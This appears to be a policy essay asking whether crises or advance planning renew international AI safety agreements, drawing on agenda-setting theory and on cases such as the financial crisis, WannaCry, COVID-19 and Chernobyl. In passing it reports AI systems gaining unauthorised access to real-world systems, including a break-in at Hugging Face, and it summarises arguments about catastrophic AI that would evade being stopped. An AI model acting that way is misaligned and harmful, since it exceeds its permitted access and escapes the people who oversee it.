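# Do crises or foresight renew international cooperation on AI safety?

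## What counts as crisis, foresight and renewal

International cooperation on AI safety consists of the agreements, summits and pledges through which governments and AI companies try to limit the dangers of advanced AI. Most of it is voluntary and has developed since November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. A voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as governments keep recommitting to it, which they have done several times since 2023, often in much the same words.

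*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, endorsed safety testing, evaluations and more openness from companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nearly three years later, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders again asked for testing, independent evaluation and transparency, and proposed that UN members explore an international institution. Some analysts think governments return to earlier promises like these only when a shock pushes them. Others put more weight on preparation, such as a scheduled meeting, a scientific assessment or a text drafted when there was no crisis. If the first group is right, governments should get ready to use the next shock, and if the second is right, they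 should set dates and thresholds now.

### The terms

A crisis is an event that causes or plainly threatens serious harm and forces governments to respond quickly, as the financial crisis of 2007–08 did. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) credit that crisis with producing the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and the bank rules known as Basel III. They also observe that the way an incident is framed affects whether people see it as an isolated failure or as a wider threat that calls for an exceptional response. If an event counted as a crisis only because governments later signed an agreement, crises would produce agreements by definition. The quick response in the definition therefore has to mean emergency measures, such as rescuing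 a bank or shutting down a system. Whether an international agreement follows is a separate question, and it is the one in dispute.

A capability shock is a sudden public demonstration of what an AI model can do, without serious harm having occurred. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was one, because it changed what officials thought AI could do and no disaster came with it. A crisis, unlike a shock, involves serious harm. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as physical injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. By that definition, a model that shows in a sealed test how it would break into a hospital's computers has not caused an incident. An actual break-in would be an incident, but the damage might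 still be too small to make it a crisis.

Outsiders often cannot tell how much damage an incident caused. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Foresight is action on a risk before it has caused harm, based on forecasts, scientific assessment or a planned schedule. A warning counts only if somebody acts on it. The UN General Assembly took this kind of action in August 2025, when it set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Another form is the trigger, a condition agreed in advance that sets off a defined response. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) points out that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and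 Google DeepMind already contain triggers, which require stricter safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability. But these triggers operate inside each company and do not specify what governments, rival companies and the operators of power grids or hospitals would do in response. Mengesha argues that AI governance has to build this coordination before the events that usually create institutions, partly because severe and fast-moving harms leave little room for learning by doing.

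Renewal is the continuation of an international arrangement after its first form has ended, and it has three grades. The lowest is meeting again. The Bletchley text ended with the hope of another meeting in 2024, and governments met in Seoul that May. The middle grade is restating a promise, with new words or new signatures but no new duties. The leaders' call of September 2026 belongs here for now, because it only proposes exploring an institution. The highest grade is strengthening, in which the parties take on stricter or more enforceable obligations. Basel III, for example, raised the capital that banks had to hold. An arrangement can also move down the grades, since governments may keep meeting but promise less each time.

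### Three theories of sudden change

Political scientists have argued for decades about why governments ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months. Three of their ideas are directly relevant to renewal.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Birkland treats them as focusing events, which draw public and official attention to a problem. By his definition, such an event is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and strikes a particular place or group. Officials and the public also learn of it at almost the same moment, which gives officials and industry little time to keep it quiet. A pandemic that spreads for months is a crisis, but it fits this definition poorly.

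Television viewers could see the oil that the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled on the Alaskan coast in 1989, and the outrage broke what Birkland describes as a fourteen-year logjam in Congress over oil-spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, another of Birkland's cases, had less concrete political results. Nobody could photograph its effects, and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. On this theory, strengthening should follow harm that people can see, and a capability shock should achieve less. AI resembles the reactor more than the tanker in this respect, because a model's intrusion into a computer network leaves nothing comparable for the public to see.

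Birkland (2019) explored the limits of his own theory in a conference paper, questioning whether an event with a definite place and time leaves less doubt about its causes. One government can see an AI incident as a careless test while another sees a machine out of control, and they will want different remedies. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields, so a finding about oil spills can't simply be assumed to hold for AI.

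John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, explains why a shock by itself is seldom enough to bring major change. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, issues gain and lose attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often over years and before anyone in power has asked for them. The political stream includes elections, the public mood and the balance of organised interests. Major change becomes possible when the three meet in a policy window, a limited time in which a change that was politically impossible can be adopted. A recent survey of research in this tradition by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describes these windows as often fleeting. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that attention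 tends to jump to another problem before officials can weigh options from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before the attention arrives. They add that many windows open, but most close too soon for anyone to use them.

If Kingdon is right, a shock should lead only to a meeting or a statement when no proposal is finished, and a finished proposal should wait until the politics shift. Strengthening cooperation would then require both a finished proposal and a political shift. Kingdon also noticed that some windows open on schedule, as when a law expires or a budget falls due. This part of his account gets less attention than the part about disasters, but it matters here because a treaty can create such windows with a review clause, which requires the parties to reassess their obligations at set intervals. These windows open without a disaster, although the parties may still not use them.

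In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at longer periods and found that policy in a given field usually changes very little for years, then changes a great deal in a short burst. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. During the stable years, a small circle of officials, experts and firms controls the issue and maintains a favourable image of it. Critics who fail to change policy within that circle take the issue to courts, local governments or other committees. Once the issue's image changes in one place, it changes more easily in the next, and the circle can quickly lose control.

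Nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main examples. American press coverage had turned hostile and the industry's protected position had begun to weaken well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident did not start the change. For international arrangements, their work gives reason to expect many renewals of the two lower grades and a few large jumps. The size of a jump would depend on the pressure that built up beforehand as well as on the event that released it. The severity of an incident might therefore not predict whether an agreement follows or how large it is.

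All three theories grew out of domestic politics in the United States, and their conditions are harder to meet in international politics. A state that declines to sign a treaty can't be outvoted the way a minority in Congress can, so the politics must be favourable in several countries at once. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises help with this, because urgency and a changed sense of the downsides can temporarily overcome vetoes. They also accept that although crises have reliably produced governance of some kind, it has not reliably been good.

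### Five questions for every case

Crisis and foresight can often each explain the same agreement. The following questions are about facts that would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

1. What had governments already scheduled or drafted before the shock? A shock cannot have caused a date or a text that existed before it. The Exxon Valdez case shows how much this question can uncover, since a fourteen-year logjam means that legislators had been working on the problem for fourteen years before the ship ran aground.

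2. What changed afterwards in date, content or membership? If a meeting takes place on the planned day, with the planned text and the expected countries, the shock probably did little, however many speakers mentioned it. An earlier date, a new obligation or the arrival of a government that had stayed away is better evidence.

3. How long did the change take? Windows close, so a response that comes years later needs some further explanation. Great speed is ambiguous, however. Negotiators who agree on a detailed text within weeks of a shock have very likely taken it from a drawer.

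4. Was there harm, or only a demonstration? This separates a crisis from a capability shock. It matters for policy because a demonstration costs far less than a disaster, and if demonstrations are enough to bring governments back, the case for waiting on a catastrophe weakens.

5. Did the result bind anyone, and did it last? A treaty can be binding on paper and go unratified, while a voluntary practice can survive changes of government. Either counts for more than a communiqué that nobody mentions a year later.

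### Why timing alone does not prove cause

The most common evidence for the crisis view is that governments acted after something alarming happened. In AI this is weak evidence, because new models and incidents arrive so often that almost any summit will follow one within a few weeks or months. The evidence would be stronger if shocks were rare, or if someone also counted the shocks after which governments did nothing.

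The September 2026 call shows the difficulty. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, linked it to a break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The leaders' own text partly supports the link by mentioning AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. But Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, gave a different reason. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), he told the Norwegian outlet VG that the call responded to concerns from people at AI companies about increasingly capable systems.

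The demand also predated the break-in. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent figures called in September 2025 for governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. In March 2026, four months before the break-in, a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government made another appeal, which The Elders published as *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. The timing of the leaders' call was also partly due to the calendar, since world leaders gather in New York every September. On the same day as that call, Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported, the UN's scientific panel released its first thematic brief, the product of a process that the General Assembly had set up a year earlier.

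The break-in could still have been a cause. It may have persuaded hesitant leaders to sign, or led to firmer wording in the text. Establishing that would require drafts from before and after July, or an account from a government that changed its mind.

The same caution applies to foresight, because a scheduled meeting can still owe its results to a shock that happened after it was scheduled. The plan itself may also follow from an earlier shock. The Seoul summit of 2024 was planned at Bletchley, which met within a year of ChatGPT's release. Whether Seoul counts as a result of planning or a delayed effect of a capability shock depends partly on how far back one starts. The fairest procedure is to compare each renewal with what governments had already arranged on the day before the shock, and to credit the shock only with the difference.

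### Timeline of the main arrangements

| Date | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | United States–China talks on AI, Geneva |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit and Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (opened for signature) |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
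| August 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| September 2026 | First thematic brief of the UN scientific panel |
| September 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |

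## The argument that only a crisis will produce agreement

Wilkinson and colleagues argue for the crisis view at length in their Chatham House paper of 30 March 2026, which draws on published research and interviews with crisis experts. They think international AI governance has failed because the states and companies with the most power over AI gain more by going ahead alone, not because of a lack of foresight. In their view, better summits or clearer principles would not change that, but a crisis might, by making it more damaging to do nothing.

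Their claim is narrower than "only a crisis" suggests. They write that rapid, binding and international rules for frontier AI "may only" become feasible after a crisis, but they accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow fields. A voluntary declaration signed in calm conditions therefore doesn't refute them, but a binding treaty on frontier models would.

### Four barriers to agreement

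The paper begins with the rivalry between the United States and China. The US government can already regulate its own AI companies, so it has no incentive to bind them through a treaty, and for now it prefers to shield them from regulation. The Chinese government cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Both governments also hope for a strategic advantage that no rival could match. Wilkinson and colleagues put China's expected AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion and reported private investment in the United States at $110 billion. Governments with less money worry about losing access to the technology, which has made them less willing to support strict rules.

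International institutions are too weak to override this rivalry. Most cannot force a powerful state or company to do anything. Because the UN relies on consensus, its texts tend towards what the least willing member will accept. It also lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI. The United States has weakened the system further by withdrawing from the World Health Organization (WHO) and from climate agreements. The European Union hoped that other countries would copy its AI Act, but many that seemed likely to do so have looked elsewhere for a model.

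Regulators also have far less money and information than the companies they oversee. The paper cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Most regulators lack the computers and staff to examine a frontier model themselves, and they cannot compel a company to hand over all its training data or safety results, so they depend on what companies report or agree to show them.

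The last barrier is the lack of shared facts. A treaty needs some agreement on how large the risk is and what would count as a breach. Wilkinson and colleagues think this is becoming harder to reach, because trust in governments, scientists and the media has fallen and because companies carry out most of the testing. Developers have commercial reasons not to disclose what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses.

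A crisis would affect the four barriers differently. It might temporarily change what Washington and Beijing want, and it might bring weak institutions more money and wider powers. But it would not quickly supply a regulator with engineers, and it could deepen governments' disagreement about the facts if each blamed the other. Part of the diagnosis may also already be out of date. In March 2026 the authors described AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers, although they expected attention to grow within two years. The leaders' call for control of frontier AI came six months later, but leaders who pay attention to AI may still refuse to accept limits on it.

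### What a crisis is supposed to change

According to the paper, a government holds out for as long as coordination looks worse than inaction. It can already see the drawbacks of coordination, such as losing its lead over rivals or fighting its own industry, while the harms of inaction are uncertain and mostly lie in the future. A crisis makes those harms immediate. It also shortens the time for decisions and moves authority to a few officials or experts, which weakens the people who would normally block a change. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the shift to these temporary circumstances, not to leaders becoming more far-sighted.

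A government can also change its mind because coordination has become easier. If negotiators have already agreed on a text and on a way to check compliance, joining is easier, so a smaller shock may be enough to persuade it, and in some cases no shock would be necessary. The paper's advice to prepare concerns making coordination easier, while its argument about crises concerns how shocks give governments more reason to coordinate.

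Whether a crisis leads to good rules depends on four factors, according to the paper. The first is whether the event is framed as a shared threat. Second, someone must be able to decide quickly, and others must accept that person's right to do so, or the response will break up into separate national efforts. Third, governments need existing pathways, such as a legal mandate, an international forum or an emergency procedure. Crises speed up the use of these pathways but rarely create them. Fourth, enough governments and companies must still gain from keeping the new rules after the emergency. Policy entrepreneurs, as political scientists call them, build the necessary coalitions and arrange decisions in an order that makes reforms hard to undo.

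The paper also describes the kind of crisis most likely to lead to lasting rules. Such a crisis causes undeniable damage, such as infrastructure failures or deaths, in a field where experts are already respected and some coordinating body exists. Above all, it hurts every major power to a similar degree, so none gains much by refusing to agree. If one country suffers much more than the others, its rivals may see an advantage and its own leaders will look for someone to blame.

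For AI, equal harm is a hard condition to meet. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an accident would probably be traceable to one country, and the other could treat it as negligence or even an attack. A failure that froze banks in both countries would come closer to equal harm. But the two countries mostly use different companies' models, so even a very large failure might harm only one of them.

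### The financial crisis of 2007–08

The financial crisis is the paper's strongest case. Wilkinson and colleagues put the loss in global asset values at more than $2 trillion and describe banks failing and credit freezing in all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries responded with guarantees, loans and rescues. The two main international results, the Financial Stability Board and Basel III, built on earlier arrangements.

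The Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB* traces the Board to the Financial Stability Forum, which the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of rich democracies, founded in 1999. They acted on the advice of Hans Tietmeyer, then president of Germany's central bank. The Forum brought together treasuries, central banks, supervisors and international financial institutions. In November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, leaders of the larger G20 group called on it to admit more members. On 2 April 2009, the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* gave the Forum a broader mandate and a stronger institutional basis, and renamed it the Financial Stability Board.

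The Bank for International Settlements' *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009), a press release from the day after the declaration, sets out the differences between the two bodies. The Board kept the Forum's work of assessing weaknesses in the financial system, overseeing action on them and helping authorities exchange information. It took on six more tasks, including planning for the failure of large cross-border firms and running early-warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund. Membership opened to the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission. Members committed to implementing international standards and undergoing periodic peer reviews.

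The crisis led to new members, tasks and duties within about five months, but the forum itself already existed. The new duties strengthened it, though only modestly at first. *G-20 creates Financial Stability Board from FSF*, a report from that April on the trade website Risk.net, questioned how strong the mandate would be, noting that the Board had no power to make members "comply or explain", meaning follow a recommendation or justify ignoring it. The Board did not become a legal entity, a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, until January 2013.

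Basel III had an even longer history. At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of ten leading economies set up the committee that writes these rules, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. The committee introduced its first capital standard in 1988 and proposed a second in 1999, as the regulatory history *Basel III A* recounts. Basel III was thus the third version of an existing agreement. In April 2009 the G20 leaders even decided to wait for an economic recovery before improving the second version.

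The committee published the last parts of Basel III in December 2017 and January 2019. The consultancy Forvis Mazars reports in *Basel III* that most of the framework has applied in the EU since 2025 and that the Bank of England issued its final rules in January 2026. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes in *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) that American regulators did not propose their rules for these last parts until 19 March 2026. That was more than seventeen years after the worst months of the crisis, which is longer than any policy window stays open. The crisis started the reform and made it ambitious, but a permanent committee with regular meetings had to carry it through.

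The history of these bodies also supports the crisis view. The governors created the Basel Committee after the failure of Herstatt, a West German bank, disturbed currency and banking markets. The G7 founded the Forum within two years of the start of the Asian financial crisis. It may take one crisis to create institutions before a later one can strengthen them. If so, AI governance would still need a first crisis comparable to Herstatt's failure. The AI safety institutes are evidence against this, since governments began to create them in 2023 after a capability shock rather than a disaster.

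Wilkinson and colleagues also warn about who writes the rules. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the reforms that followed, because rich economies dominated the bodies where much of the work took place.

### WannaCry, 2017

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays) infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Wilkinson and colleagues' paper. In Britain it disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services, at a cost of £92 million. The worldwide cost was around $8 billion. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying an internet domain name.

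After the attack, Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies and brought cyber risks into the work of its central emergency unit. The National Cyber Security Centre, which coordinated the response to the attack with private companies, was new but already in place. The authors concede that the attack led to very little internationally, because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

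They do credit WannaCry with helping states and experts clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits. A footnote in the same paper weakens this claim by dating the UN's norms for state behaviour in cyberspace to 2015, two years before the attack. UN negotiators later reaffirmed those norms and worked out how to apply them, finishing in 2025, when a permanent UN forum took over. Some cybersecurity experts think WannaCry gave these talks important context, which is plausible. By the grades of renewal, though, the attack at most helped to restate promises that already existed.

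The paper suggests, based on WannaCry, that a narrow, technical crisis may be easier to handle than a broad one, because experts can coordinate informally and leaders don't have to negotiate. This fits awkwardly with the paper's main argument. It may well be true of repairing computers, but a binding treaty on frontier AI would need the negotiation between leaders that WannaCry allowed governments to avoid.

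### COVID-19

COVID-19 was easily large enough to be the kind of crisis this argument relies on. Wilkinson and colleagues cite more than 7 million deaths in official data and an estimate of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. The WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, and its members were already bound by the International Health Regulations, which set rules for outbreaks. Governments still acted independently. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures while China imposed mandatory quarantines, and the countries that could afford vaccines put their own populations first.

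The paper attributes the failure to the factors that were missing. Governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed one another, scientific advice became a partisan matter, and the WHO had no means of enforcement. Governments had an obvious common interest in controlling the disease, but it did not overcome these problems.

COVID-19 did lead to an international agreement. WHO members decided to negotiate one in December 2021, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began. It is legally binding in form, but Wilkinson and colleagues find its guidance missing or non-binding on critical points, including fair access to vaccines and lasting finance for preparedness. The United States, which was withdrawing from the WHO, stayed out. Wilkinson and colleagues' verdict of "little or no durable international architecture"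 is still somewhat harsh, because governments had no treaty devoted to pandemics before COVID-19 and would probably not have one now without the pandemic. The case shows that a crisis can achieve something, but little relative to the harm it does.

### What three crises can prove

All three cases begin with a crisis. Comparing them can help show which crises lead to agreement, but it can't show whether agreement needs a crisis. Testing that would require looking at risks that had not yet led to disaster and counting how often governments agreed anyway. States signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, for example, before any major disaster in either place.

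Wilkinson and colleagues recommend off-the-shelf agreements, which negotiators draft in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly. Their best example, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, limits a group of gases used in refrigeration and appears to have been agreed without a crisis. A full draft existed for years before it gained enough political support, and Wilkinson and colleagues mention no disaster that produced that support.

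The results of the three crises are mixed as well. WannaCry and COVID-19 led to few new international institutions or rules relative to the damage they did. The financial crisis led to a good deal of change, but much of it was wider powers and stricter standards for bodies that governments already had. This supports the authors' advice to build institutions early better than it supports their claim that a crisis can break the deadlock.

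It is also hard to tell why the financial crisis turned out differently from COVID-19. According to this argument, the financial crisis met four conditions at once (equal harm, existing institutions, a clear understanding of the causes and concentrated authority), and COVID-19 did not meet them. With only one clear success and one clear failure, any one of the conditions could explain the whole difference. The conditions were also judged after the results were known. The WHO existed before 2020, just as the Financial Stability Forum existed before 2008, and the Forum had no enforcement powers either. Counting only the Forum as adequate preparation requires a reason other than the cooperation that followed.

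Wilkinson and colleagues answer some of these objections. They say they do not consider crises desirable, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". They would prefer states, institutions and companies to agree on a solution in advance, but they doubt this will happen. They therefore want governments to have drafts, technical staff and lines of communication ready, because rules improvised after a disaster would probably be bad. On this reading, governments use foresight to prepare the text and the institutions, and a crisis creates the political will to adopt them. A 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, gives similar advice without counting on a crisis. It answers the complaint that international forums are talking shops by pointing out that governments without trusted channels can only watch as harms unfold.

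One difficulty with this reply is that the barriers to a treaty might also block preparation for one. An off-the-shelf agreement is useful only if states have already settled its main obligations and how to monitor them. Its proponents answer that drafting demands little of governments, which can take part without signing or paying for anything and can leave disputes over enforcement and sovereignty until later. That could work for an agreement to notify other countries of accidents. But in an agreement to limit frontier models, those disputes would be most of the subject, and if they were postponed, diplomats would have to resolve them during an emergency.

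### Other defenders and critics

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make world leaders act on AI safety. He said the head of one leading AI company had privately described such a disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. The remark is second-hand, and Russell did not name the speaker. It suggests that some people in the industry share this view, but it is not evidence of how governments would behave.

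Much of the argument outside policy institutes is about "warning shots", events that reveal a larger danger without being the worst that could happen. The term covers both crises and capability shocks. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these events are important because people tend not to act without them. It gives the example of its author, who ate pizza several times a week in Rome, knew that it was unhealthy, and stopped only after a blood test showed a high level of fat. But the test was routine and the author still felt fine, so the story is at least as good an argument for regular measurement, which in AI would mean scheduled tests and scientific assessments.

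A shock also affects people differently depending on what they already know. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how its author had spent years thinking about what a talking computer would imply, and compares those thoughts to a row of dominoes that ChatGPT knocked over. ChatGPT could not have the same effect on someone who had never considered the matter. Kingdon's point about ready proposals therefore applies to individuals too, which is another reason to doubt that a crisis can replace preparation.

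The most systematic criticism is in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a mid-2026 essay that lists eight conditions for a warning shot to succeed. The event has to be likely and come while there is still time to respond. It must be vivid and sudden, since people get used to gradual change. It must also surprise people, and they must attribute it to AI. Then it has to turn them against further AI development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready. The essay tests possible disasters against all but the last condition and finds serious weaknesses in each.

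An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid enough, but investigators might never establish that AI played a part, since they still have not settled where COVID-19 came from. Governments might also respond by using more AI, for instance to monitor orders of genetic material. Military uses would impress generals and encourage them to invest. The reaction to a cyberattack depends largely on what ordinary people notice. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack left little impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but it led to queues for petrol and panic buying, and the White House became directly involved. That contrast fits Birkland's finding about visible harm. According to the essay, even after an attack like that, most of the reaction would probably go into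 AI for defence.

The essay concludes that a warning shot that brings an adequate response may never come, so governments should act now. However, its standard for an adequate response is much higher than that of Wilkinson and colleagues. It calls for an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, and by that standard a treaty on testing or incident reporting would be a failure, though for Chatham House it could be a large success. The two can therefore agree about what would happen after a disaster and still disagree about whether the response had worked.

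*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a further reason not to wait for a crisis. It argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make the clumsy mistakes that let people stop it in time. A disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and they probably wouldn't learn much from it about stronger ones. If that is right, the rules that governments wrote to prevent a repeat of that disaster could be badly suited to the next system.

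Another essay titled *Warning shots*, published after the Hugging Face break-in, argues that the historical precedents are the wrong comparison. In other fields, politicians could usually wait for a disaster because it was unlikely to kill them. A single AI incident could kill everyone, and there may be no smaller one beforehand. Leaders who understood this would want to act early, and minor incidents or public statements by experts might be enough to persuade them. This is the most direct challenge to the crisis view, because it disputes that past behaviour is a good guide to what governments will do about AI. However, it would persuade only leaders who accept how large the danger is, and disagreement over basic facts is one of the barriers that made Wilkinson and colleagues doubt early action.

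## Chernobyl and the ozone layer as earlier tests

People who think that disasters produce treaties often cite the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the explosion with forcing governments into binding conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. People who put more trust in foresight tend to cite the treaties on the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation, because governments began negotiating them before anyone had observed serious damage. But both cases involved a mix of crisis and foresight. Diplomats based much of the Chernobyl conventions on guidelines that had already been published, and the ozone treaties became much stricter after an alarming discovery.

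### Five months in 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), and by then instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments took the matter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sets nuclear safety standards.

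On 21 May the Agency's Board of Governors decided to have experts draft two agreements, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping a country that has suffered one. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records what followed. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and had agreed on both texts by 15 August. The Board sent the texts to the Agency's General Conference on 22 September, and a special session of the Conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once.

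The regular meeting calendar played a small part in this. The IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987) shows that the Agency scheduled the special session just before its annual conference, which was already due to open on 29 September. Many delegates would have been in Vienna that week even without the Chernobyl accident, but they would have had no conventions to adopt.

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect quickly, on 27 October, because it needed the consent of only three states and a wait of thirty days. The assistance convention followed in February 1987.

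### The guidelines that already existed

Governments had been thinking about nuclear accidents for almost thirty years before Chernobyl. Watanabe's 1987 review of the Agency's treaties, *Multilateral conventions*, dates the Agency's first plan for helping members after a radiation accident to 1959. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the Agency in 1963, and from 1977 some European states agreed to notify each other quickly of accidents.

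A treaty open to every country was much harder to reach. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of studies by nuclear lawyers, describes a draft assistance agreement from the mid-1960s that the IAEA abandoned as unattainable. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 revived the idea. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that government representatives prepare a convention. In 1982, 44 of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire said they might need outside help after a major radiation accident. But the IAEA's Board only asked experts to study the options. Since a treaty would take time to negotiate, the Agency began with advisory guidelines, which might later become the basis for a binding text.

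Two sets of guidelines resulted. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) offered countries model terms for giving and receiving help. The agency's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) suggested when neighbouring countries should warn each other and what information they should share. The Soviet Union took part in the expert meeting that produced the notification guidelines, two years before it failed to give such a warning about Chernobyl.

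The notification convention reused a large part of them:

| Subject | Guidelines, 1985 | Convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary model for neighbouring states | Binding on every party, at any distance |
| Events to report | Actual or potential release across a border that could be of "radiological safety significance" | Almost the same definition |
| Data to send | Seven items, including the time and nature of the accident, the weather and monitoring results | The same seven, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
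| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Secrecy | Recipients keep all information confidential | Recipients may use information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence |
| Joint emergency planning and exercises | A detailed section | Left out |
| Role of the IAEA | None in the warning itself | Passes warnings and data to other states |

The assistance convention has a similar relationship to its guidelines, and its preamble mentions the Agency's work on them. Both texts leave overall control of the assistance to the country that asked for it, while the helpers' own leader directs their staff and equipment. Both cover costs, immunities and disputes. The guidelines explicitly stated that no country was obliged to offer help. The convention requires a country to decide promptly whether it will help, but still allows it to refuse. The Agency's working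 draft was firmer and called for countries to use their "best endeavours" to assist, but the negotiators removed that wording.

The convention took one of its weaknesses almost word for word from the 1985 guidelines. Norbert Pelzer, one of the lawyers in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA collection, points out that the convention's definition of a reportable accident lets the country where the accident happened judge whether the release matters to anyone else. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union maintained that no harmful release had reached other states, so on Pelzer's reading it could have kept silent without breaking the convention. The guidelines also contained a more mechanical test, under which a plant's emergency alert would trigger a warning abroad if its emergency planning zone crossed a border. The negotiators dropped this test, though it would have been little use in 1986,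 when the nearest foreign country was hundreds of kilometres from the reactor.

### What the accident changed

On 25 April 1986, the day before the explosion, governments had two sets of voluntary guidelines and no date for turning them into a treaty. The accident is therefore the reason the rules became binding, the reason this happened when it did, and the reason so many countries took part. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, was asked what difference the notification agreement would have made in April. He replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", the Los Angeles Times reported. According to the IAEA's record of the special session, Hungary's delegate said it was sad that the international community had needed a major accident to reach agreement.

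The speed owed more to preparation. The expert group had earlier work to draw on, without which it would have had trouble producing two treaties in under four weeks. It also had the easier part of the problem, because governments had put off the argument over how safe reactors must be.

The claim that the Cold War had been blocking such conventions is only partly convincing. Pelzer agrees that the East–West confrontation made agreement harder in 1986. But Soviet and American experts had attended the same meetings on the guidelines, and the recorded objection to a treaty in the early 1980s was the time it would take. The earlier accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, sent none of consequence abroad, and led to advisory texts after about five years, whereas Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe and led to binding conventions in five months. That fits the view that governments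 respond to harm they can measure on their own territory, although negotiators after Chernobyl could also build on the work done after Three Mile Island.

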